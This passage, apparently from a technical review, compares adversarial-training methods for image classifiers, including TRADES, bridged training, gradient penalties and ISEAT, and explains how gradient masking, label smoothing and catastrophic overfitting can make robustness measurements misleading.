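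Croce and Hein later tested both networks with AutoAttack. The TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 53.08%, and the network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%. PGD had therefore overstated the robustness of both, but TRADES kept its advantage of about nine points. Its natural error was about 2 points higher than the older network's, and its boundary error was about 11 points lower.

Robustness depends on the perturbation used in training as well as the penalty. Zhang, Xing and colleagues also tested an earlier regularisation method that perturbs training images with Gaussian noise instead of searching for a damaging change. A network trained this way was 94.64% accurate on clean images but 0.15% accurate under a PGD attack.

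### Virtual adversarial training as a defence

Virtual adversarial training used nearly the same penalty four years before TRADES. Miyato and colleagues designed it to reduce overfitting, and its power iteration is a weaker search than PGD. In 2017, they compared how often CIFAR-10 networks misclassified virtual adversarial examples. These examples come from the same kind of search as the training penalty, so a network can do well on them and still fail against PGD.

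Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) tested the penalty as a defence in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* They trained networks on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and up to 32,000 unlabelled ones, and applied the KL penalty to the unlabelled images with a PGD search. This raised accuracy under a 20-step attack by 12.9 points over methods that ignored the unlabelled images. An adapted version of virtual adversarial training scored 6.4 points lower, so it achieved about half the gain.

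On SVHN, the PGD version gained 16.9 points and virtual adversarial training was only 1.6 points behind, possibly because power iteration loses less when the perturbation budget is small. The budget was 0.01 on SVHN and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10.

Uesato and colleagues found a better use for the unlabelled images on CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the rest, and then ran adversarial training with those labels. Combined with the KL penalty, this method reached 54.1% robust accuracy, compared with 32.5% from the 4,000 labelled images alone and 55.5% when every image had its true label. With more images from the web, it reached 56.30% under the strongest attack they used, and Croce and Hein measured 56.03% with AutoAttack.

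*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a similar comparison. A penalty modelled on virtual adversarial training gained little from unlabelled images, while robust self-training, which fixes a label for each image in advance, did much better. The paper suggests that fixing the labels is important. A KL penalty only trains the network to match its own current prediction, which may be wrong or change during training.

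### A penalty that can shrink the margin

Kim, Lee and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 with ordinary adversarial training and another with TRADES. The two networks had similar accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, at 53.94% and 52.98% respectively. The TRADES network was smoother, with a lower average KL divergence between its outputs on clean and attacked test images, but it was less confident in the correct class and had much smaller probability margins.

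Kim, Lee and colleagues trace the smaller margins to the KL penalty. A network can reduce the divergence in two ways: by making the perturbed prediction more confident, or by making the clean prediction less confident. For the cat photograph whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the clean cat probability is

ln(0.9 / 0.7) − ln(0.1 / 0.3) ≈ 1.35.

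The derivative is positive, so lowering the clean probability lowers the penalty. But the two predictions share weights, so this doesn't prove that the whole penalty reduces the margin. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore measured the full gradient during training and found that following it did reduce the margin on clean images.

The proposed remedy, bridged adversarial training, adds points on the line between the clean image and the attacked one. With one such point, the penalty is the divergence from the clean prediction to the middle one plus the divergence from the middle one to the attacked one. If the cat probability goes from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7, the two divergences add up to 0.062 nats, about half of the 0.116 nats between the clean and attacked predictions directly. The penalty also pulls less on the clean prediction, because that pull now depends on the middle prediction, which is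 closer to it than the attacked one.

The table gives the results for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, where each network faced the same budget in testing as in training.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 50.87% | 72.43% | 24.24% |
| TRADES | 82.22% | 48.90% | 70.01% | 14.63% |
| Bridged | 84.84% | 52.41% | 77.56% | 25.06% |

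Bridging halves the penalty in the cat example, but a lower penalty weight is unlikely to fully explain how its results differ from those of TRADES. With a higher weight of 8, the bridged network had a clean accuracy of 82.61%, close to that of the TRADES network, but still had 52.37% accuracy under AutoAttack. A more serious complication is that bridged training searches for perturbations using the cross-entropy loss, while TRADES uses the KL divergence. *PRBench* found that this change alone can shift AutoAttack accuracy by more than a percentage point.

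The advantage at the usual budget also disappears with some other improvements to training. With 500,000 extra images, the bridged network was 59.54% accurate under AutoAttack and the TRADES network 59.45%. With adversarial weight perturbation, TRADES was slightly ahead, at 51.05% against 50.42%. The objection is stronger for large budgets. On MNIST with a budget of 0.45, the TRADES network was 99.42% accurate on clean digits but 0.53% accurate under AutoAttack, while the bridged network's accuracies were 97.72% and 76.09%. Kim, Lee and colleagues confirm that training failed to minimise the TRADES network's KL term.

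### Splitting the KL loss

The two ways of lowering the divergence correspond to two parts of its gradient. Let p and q be the clean and perturbed predictions, and z and z′ their logits. The gradient of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to the perturbed logit of class j is

qⱼ − pⱼ,

which is the gradient of an ordinary cross-entropy loss with the clean prediction as the label. With respect to the clean logit of class j, it is

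pⱼ Σₖ pₖ [(zⱼ − zₖ) − (z′ⱼ − z′ₖ)].

This is the gradient of a weighted squared error. The error compares the gap between each pair of logits before and after the perturbation, and weights each pair by the product of the two classes' clean probabilities. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023) use this split in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*.

For the cat photograph, the gradient is −0.2 for the perturbed cat logit and 0.12 for the clean one, so a training step raises the perturbed logit and lowers the clean one. The effect on the clean logit is weak when the clean prediction is very confident, because it depends on the product of the class probabilities, which is 0.09 for (0.9, 0.1) but only 0.0099 for (0.99, 0.01).

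Virtual adversarial training leaves out the second part because it treats the clean prediction as a constant during the weight update. Miyato and colleagues found that this improved accuracy on new data. Uesato and colleagues also treat the clean prediction as a constant. The argument about margins therefore applies to TRADES, whose weight update accounts for changes in both predictions, but not directly to these methods.

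### Networks smoother than their data

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) object to the goal of keeping predictions constant in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. An attack within the budget should not change the true label, but it may make an image more ambiguous. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" is 0.9 for a clean image and 0.7 for a blurrier neighbour. A classifier that predicts both correctly has a divergence of 0.116 nats, while one that predicts 0.9 for both has a divergence of zero. Training for a low divergence favours the second classifier, although the first describes the images better.

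Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the prediction at each perturbed image with the correct probabilities for that same image. Nobody knows those probabilities for real photographs. Pang and colleagues get around this with the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not satisfy but true distances do. Let R be the usual robust error, measured as a distance, and C the amount by which the correct probabilities themselves vary within the budget. Then

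|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C.

Lowering R reduces the upper limit on SCORE, so it helps at first. Once R is below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit, because the network is becoming smoother than the data. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when R fell to about that value. Pang and colleagues propose this as an explanation for robust overfitting but don't regard it as conclusive.

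Distances worked poorly as training losses. In adversarial training of a ResNet-18, the sum of absolute differences gave at best 47.76% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.02% for KL divergence. Squared error gave 54.63%. It is the square of the l2 distance and not itself a distance, but a version of the inequality still holds for it. Pang and colleagues then replaced KL divergence with squared error in two training methods, and also tried capping the loss on any single image.

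| Training | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training | Squared error, limited | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error, limited | 83.75% | 49.57% |

For TRADES, replacing KL divergence with squared error mostly improves clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rises by 0.43 points, not much more than the spread between training runs. These results support squared error as a practical choice, but they don't establish that KL divergence did worse because it made the network too smooth. The two losses also differ in how strongly they respond to very low probabilities.

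A larger experiment shows more directly how far raising the weight improves robustness. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks with squared error and a million generated images. Raising the weight from 2 to 4 increased AutoAttack accuracy from 60.13% to 61.11%, but raising it to 6 reduced accuracy to 60.78%. Clean accuracy fell throughout, from 89.28% to 86.64%. Between weights of 4 and 6, the boundary error still fell by 0.9 points, but the natural error rose by 1.25.

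*D2R* (2025) trains a robust network alongside a second network that guides it. It combines the two losses, using KL divergence for differences between distributions and squared error for the overall deviation.

### Penalising gradients on clean images

All the methods so far perturb the training images. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) instead trained networks for robustness by penalising the sum of the absolute values in the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean image. To first order, an attack with an l-infinity budget ε can increase the loss by at most ε times this sum, so the penalty estimates the effect of an attack without running one.

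They tested it on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, starting from a network that others had already trained in the ordinary way.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the standard perturbation budget and took 63% as long per batch. The accuracy gap between the two methods is smaller at lower budgets, as expected of a first-order approximation. Increasing the penalty's weight raised AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

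Earlier attempts had gone badly. In the comparison by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a gradient penalty was 95.34% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under PGD. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference largely to activation functions, the non-linear functions that a network applies between its layers. Many older networks use ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. GeLU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU. Training a network to reduce its input gradient requires differentiating that gradient again, and with ReLU the result can be misleading because the gradient changes in jumps.

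They tested this explanation by replacing the activation function in a ResNet-50 and keeping the training recipe the same.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 33.40% |

The choice of activation hardly affects adversarial training, but the gradient penalty works only with smooth activations. Even with these, performance collapsed without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a low learning rate at the start.

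This penalty acts on the loss rather than the KL divergence, and it needs correct labels. For a linear two-class model, the loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖, where p is the probability of the correct class and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A network could therefore keep the penalty low by becoming extremely confident without moving its decision boundary. The AutoAttack results show that the Swin Transformer did more than become confident, since one of the four attacks uses no gradients.

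Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also improved robustness without penalising the size of the gradient, by training a network so that its class gradients lined up with the edges in each image. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was well below that of the other two methods, but far above the 0% of ordinary training.

### Uneven smoothness

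An average penalty can fall while some images become more vulnerable. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, followed individual CIFAR-10 training images through adversarial training and measured how much an attack raised the loss on each. The differences between images grew during training. By the end, an attack raised the loss by at least 1 on 12.4% of the images and did not raise it on 12.1%. In the most robust version of the network, about half of the training images kept their label when the perturbation was twice the budget, and about 14% kept it however far the image moved in the attack's direction.

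In a first experiment, Li and Spratling penalised logit changes only for the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. Strengthening the penalty made vulnerability more even and raised robust accuracy on test images. The gain in robust accuracy was smaller than the drop in vulnerability because clean accuracy fell.

Their full method, instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training (ISEAT), adds this term to the adversarial loss of each image:

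λ w ‖z(x + δ; θ + v) − z(x; θ)‖².

Here z gives the logits, δ is the attack on the image, and v is a small change to the network's weights θ that also raises the loss. The factor w depends on the image's vulnerability rank within its batch, falling from 1 for the most vulnerable image to almost zero for the least. λ sets the overall strength.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
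| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | ISEAT | 86.02% | 56.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 56.15% | 25.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | ISEAT | 53.19% | 28.17% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 90.55% | 47.48% |
| SVHN | ISEAT | 91.08% | 54.04% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the extra robustness didn't reduce clean accuracy, which suggests that the usual trade-off between the two comes partly from smoothing images that didn't need it. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness to input changes, because the method also perturbs the weights. Weight perturbation alone brought CIFAR-10 networks of the same type to 54.04% robust accuracy.

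### Rankings across training methods

In the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, TRADES does not consistently beat ordinary adversarial training, even though only TRADES penalises the divergence directly. This suggests that lower divergence does not always mean higher robustness.

| Comparison | Network | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks, tested by Croce and Hein | Wide ResNets | 44.04% | 53.08% |
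| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 48.39% | 49.14% |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 50.87% | 48.90% |
| Results collected by Li and Spratling | WRN-34-10 | 53.42% | 53.40% |

The nine-point advantage of the original TRADES network almost vanishes in the later comparisons. Much of this is probably due to better training recipes, especially stopping before robust overfitting sets in. Raising the weight on the penalty within one method makes a network more robust over a wide range of weights. But when networks trained by different methods are compared, the one with the lower KL divergence can be equally robust or less robust, as with the networks of Kim, Lee and colleagues.

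The same is true of other smoothness measures. In the ImageNet experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the adversarially trained network had a slightly larger average input gradient than the network with the strongest gradient penalty, yet its AutoAttack accuracy was 3.6 points higher. Li and Spratling compared robust self-training with their own method, which penalizes the most vulnerable training images. The self-trained network had 57.68% accuracy under PGD and theirs had 55.95%, but on the most vulnerable tenth of training images, an attack raised the self-trained network's loss more than twice as much as theirs. Training on extra unlabelled images may have made the self-trained network more robust on test images without making it as smooth around the training images.

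Part of a KL penalty's benefit may come from easier optimisation rather than smoother predictions. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, study attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. With 20 attack steps in training, a version of TRADES reached 61.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.2% for ordinary adversarial training. With one step, the figures were 31.0% and 0%. A small change in the weights can move the worst attack to entirely different pixels, which makes the training gradient change abruptly. The paper shows that these changes are less severe when the loss combines clean and attacked images, as it does in TRADES.

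## How a model can look smooth without being robust

A weak search understates the worst-case KL divergence and overstates robust accuracy, so a vulnerable model can look both smooth and robust.

Gradient masking is the usual reason a model looks smooth without being robust. A masked gradient may be very small or noisy, or it may point the wrong way, as Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Developers can mask gradients unintentionally. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and argues for a metric that would detect it, so that researchers need not design a new attack for every network they suspect of masking.

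### Saturated softmax outputs

When a softmax output is saturated, the cross-entropy loss of a correct prediction has almost no gradient. The gradient with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), so it approaches zero as the prediction becomes certain. The KL gradient uses the clean prediction as its target, so it also vanishes when the clean and perturbed predictions are saturated on the same class.

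Rounding makes this worse. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the cat probability to exactly 1 once the cat logit leads the dog logit by about 17, and the dog probability to exactly 0 once the lead is about 100. When both have been rounded, the gradient is zero, so a gradient search cannot move even if a permitted perturbation would reverse the prediction.

Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. Auto-PGD, their improved version of PGD, reduced this only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. In the most extreme case they tested, a network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under AutoAttack.

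A loss based on logits avoids the softmax. Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks. Average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit. It was 48.53% when they divided that gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, so that multiplying all the logits by 100 has no effect on the loss. One can also search for a perturbation with a logit loss and then compute the KL divergence there, which gives another valid lower bound on the worst case.

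### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a classifier on less certain labels. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.9, the target is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with these targets and no adversarial examples. Under ordinary PGD, the model seemed far more robust than adversarially trained networks. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

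| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| One step | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logit gap as the loss | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| 18 restarts, with a different target class each time | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps, cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
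| 20 restarts from starting points that vary the output | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

The stronger attacks barely reduce the accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks but destroy that of the label-smoothed one. Perturbations that Fu and colleagues made with PGD for an ordinary network also reduced the label-smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, while the other two stayed above 85%. Many perturbations could therefore fool the label-smoothed network, but its own gradients led attacks away from them.

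Saturation cannot be the explanation, because this network's logits span less than 1. Switching to a logit loss therefore made almost no difference, but new starting points and larger steps did matter. Auto-PGD begins with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls. Fu and colleagues conclude that ordinary PGD gets stuck at poor local solutions, but they did not find out why label smoothing has this effect.

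They did not report KL scores, but this network's would probably be excellent. If its prediction matches the training target, a divergence of only 0.018 nats can change the label. Swapping the probabilities of the correct class and another class takes 0.075 nats, less than the 0.116 nats in the cat example, where the label did not change. The flat predictions would lower the score even with a perfect search, and a weak search would lower it further.

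### Sharp changes that sampling misses

Some measurements sample gradients at random points instead of searching for the worst one. The best known is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It estimates the smallest perturbation that can change the label a network assigns, so a higher score means a more robust network. Like the safe distance that Yang and colleagues derived, the score divides a logit gap by a rate of change. Here the gap is between the top logit and another class's logit, and the rate, L, is the fastest that gap changes near the image.

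To estimate L, Weng and colleagues draw 1,024 random points around the image, compute the gradient of the logit gap at each point, and record the largest gradient length. They repeat this 500 times and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 recorded values. This distribution describes maxima that have an upper limit, and they use the fitted limit as their estimate of L.

A true lower bound can't exceed the size of a successful adversarial perturbation, but CLEVER scores sometimes did in the original experiments. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the score was higher than the l2 length of a successful C&W perturbation on 25% of images when the attack targeted the least likely class. For an MNIST network with a modified activation function, the average score was 3.312, while successful C&W perturbations had an average length of 2.349. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess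 on Inception-v3 was fairly small and that the score was a valid lower bound for most images.

Goodfellow shows that the error can be arbitrarily large. In front of a vulnerable network, he places a staircase function that rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The network works almost as before, but the staircase is flat between its jumps, so the sampled gradients are all zero and CLEVER's score makes the network look extremely robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow satisfies it by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, narrow enough that random points almost never land on it.

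On CIFAR-10, the ramps must be very narrow for CLEVER to miss them. CLEVER samples 512,000 points with 3,072 values each, so to keep the chance of hitting any ramp to about 1%, each ramp can take up no more than about one part in 150 billion of its step. Ordinary 32-bit numbers cannot represent so small an interval at most pixel values, so the ramp becomes a jump again. This fits Goodfellow's second objection, that every non-constant function on a digital computer changes in jumps. He adds that units inside a network can saturate until their gradients round to zero, and that CLEVER's output does not show when this happens.

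Other measures of smoothness would also fail on the staircase. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so the Fisher information matrix is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. A random-noise KL score would still detect changes larger than the steps, because it uses only the network's outputs.

#### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for network designers, who know what their network does to its input. A designer can handle a staircase with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs it normally in the forward pass but computes gradients as if it left the image unchanged. They tested the score with BPDA on a DenseNet trained on ImageNet, using two input transformations that mask gradients. Neither transformation raised the average score against the runner-up class, which was 0.142 without a transformation,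 0.102 when they reduced each colour channel to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

They also argue that CLEVER uses logits, which do not saturate as softmax outputs do, and that sampling many points helps it escape small regions where the gradient is misleading. The first argument applies only to the output layer, but Goodfellow's example involved units inside the network.

The reply works when the evaluator knows about the masking and can locate it. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows the cause might get reasonable estimates. The reply does not help when training itself has produced the misleading gradients, as with label smoothing, because there is no separate layer to bypass. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents CLEVER as a way to estimate local Lipschitz constants, but its estimates can be too low, which makes a model look more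 robust than it is.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by changing every pixel value by the full budget in a single step. If the loss were linear within the budget, this step would find the worst perturbation. But during training, a network can develop a loss so curved that the step produces a harmless perturbation. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The paper's plain FGSM network was 85.18% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% accurate under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

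The collapse is sudden. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 that collapsed around the 23rd pass through the data. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Its gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. A linear loss has an alignment of 1. In a tiny network with four filters, one filter that amplified noise caused most of the damage, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

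Any one-step measurement would therefore give the network a better score after the collapse than before. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) tracked the difference between a network's outputs on FGSM and PGD examples, and found that it grew rapidly as soon as catastrophic overfitting began. A large gap between one-step and many-step KL scores is a similar warning.

Wong and colleagues avoided the collapse at a budget of 8/255 by starting FGSM from a random point and using a step of 10/255, which gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD. They thought the random start worked by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disproved this. PGD training worked just as well when they moved every perturbation to a corner of the permitted region (50.64% against 50.48%), and FGSM with a slightly smaller step and no randomness did about as well as FGSM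 with a random start. They concluded that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. At a budget of 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse, and accuracy was again 0%.

Other weak attacks can cause the same failure. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reproduced it with a different one-step attack, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it with two-step PGD at larger perturbation budgets. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even N-FGSM, which adds noise to the attack to prevent this failure, fails at larger budgets.

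#### Cases from 2026

The cause of catastrophic overfitting is still debated. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes it as weight drift that hardly affects the training loss. On the path between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones, the loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%.

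Pan's measurements also show that a search with too few steps can miss a collapse in robustness. Within 100 training batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Under three-step PGD, accuracy appeared to rise to 86%. Three steps of 2/255 can change an input by at most 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255, but this may not fully explain the miss, because the full-length FGSM step also missed the collapse. Kim, Park and colleagues used ten steps to measure their 1,344 networks, so they probably exposed most collapses of this kind among the 576 trained on one-step attacks.

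Pan's remedy uses the ten-step measurement to monitor robustness on held-out images. Whenever robustness drops sharply, training resets the weights to their running average. On CIFAR-10, this rule reduced the share of his main method's runs that collapsed from half to none, and the runs that used it averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### KL-guided and label-guided PGD

The choice of objective can also weaken a search. PGD that maximizes the KL divergence is the natural choice for a KL score, but it can be a poor test of robust accuracy because its strength depends on the model's prediction on the clean input.

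The two searches differ most when the clean prediction is uncertain. If it is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and truck, the KL search can increase the divergence by lowering the dog probability as well as the cat probability, even though dog is the class most likely to overtake cat. The searches can also differ if the random start raises the cat probability, say from 0.6 to 0.62. The KL gradient then points towards raising it further, while the label gradient still points towards lowering it.

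Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) measured the effect in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, using 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. They compared the KL search with searches guided by a softened label, which assigns probability 1 − α to the correct class and divides α among the other classes. When α = 0, the softened-label search is ordinary label-guided PGD.

| Network | KL-guided | Softened label, small α | α that matches the KL search |
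|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.51% | 25.3% (α = 0.00001) | between 0.00005 and 0.0001 |
| Adversarially trained | 71.58% | 57.7% (α = 0.1) | between 0.3 and 0.4 |

The percentages are accuracies under attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack. On the adversarially trained network, the KL search was about as weak as a search whose label gives the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training makes networks less confident. Comparing robust accuracies using only the KL search could therefore favour the less confident network.

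For a KL score, it is worth running both searches and keeping the larger KL divergence of the two resulting perturbations. If the label-guided perturbation has the larger divergence, the KL search did not reach the maximum.

### Checks on a measured score

No single check detects every failure. The table lists the main ones.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Catastrophic overfitting; steps too short to reach the edge of the budget | Zero gradients; searches stuck in one place |
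| More restarts | False robustness from label smoothing; poor local maxima | Zero gradients |
| Several loss functions | Saturated softmax outputs; a weak KL objective | Staircases and saturated units inside the network |
| Larger budgets | Searches that fail almost completely | Moderate overestimates |
| Gradient-free search | Zero or misleading gradients, whatever the cause | Perturbations that random changes rarely find |
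| AutoAttack | Most of these failures | Defences that weaken all four of its attacks |

Giving an attack more computation should never make it weaker. In the label-smoothing study, however, the model kept 64.01% accuracy under a ten-step attack and 74.83% under an attack with twenty shorter steps, which was already a sign that the robustness measurements were unreliable.

Larger budgets are a useful check on the attack because the correct result is known in advance. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. At a budget of 1, the attacker can substitute any image, so accuracy must be zero unless the classifier always gives the same label. Accuracy should drop well before these budgets. Lee and colleagues found that perturbations of 32/255 visibly turned a ship into an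 aeroplane and a horse into a frog, so high accuracy at that budget would be suspicious. The true worst-case KL score can never fall as the budget grows, so if the measured score falls, the search for the worst case has failed.

A gradient-free search has less information than a gradient search, so it should normally do worse. AutoAttack includes one, Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. On one CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to only 32.34%. Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. The full AutoAttack also overstated this network's robustness. It reduced accuracy to 18.50%, but running Square Attack with 30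 restarts reduced it to 7.40%.

AutoAttack measures accuracy, but its adversarial examples can also be used to check a KL score. If the KL divergence at one of these examples is larger than the value from the original search on the same image, the original score was too low.
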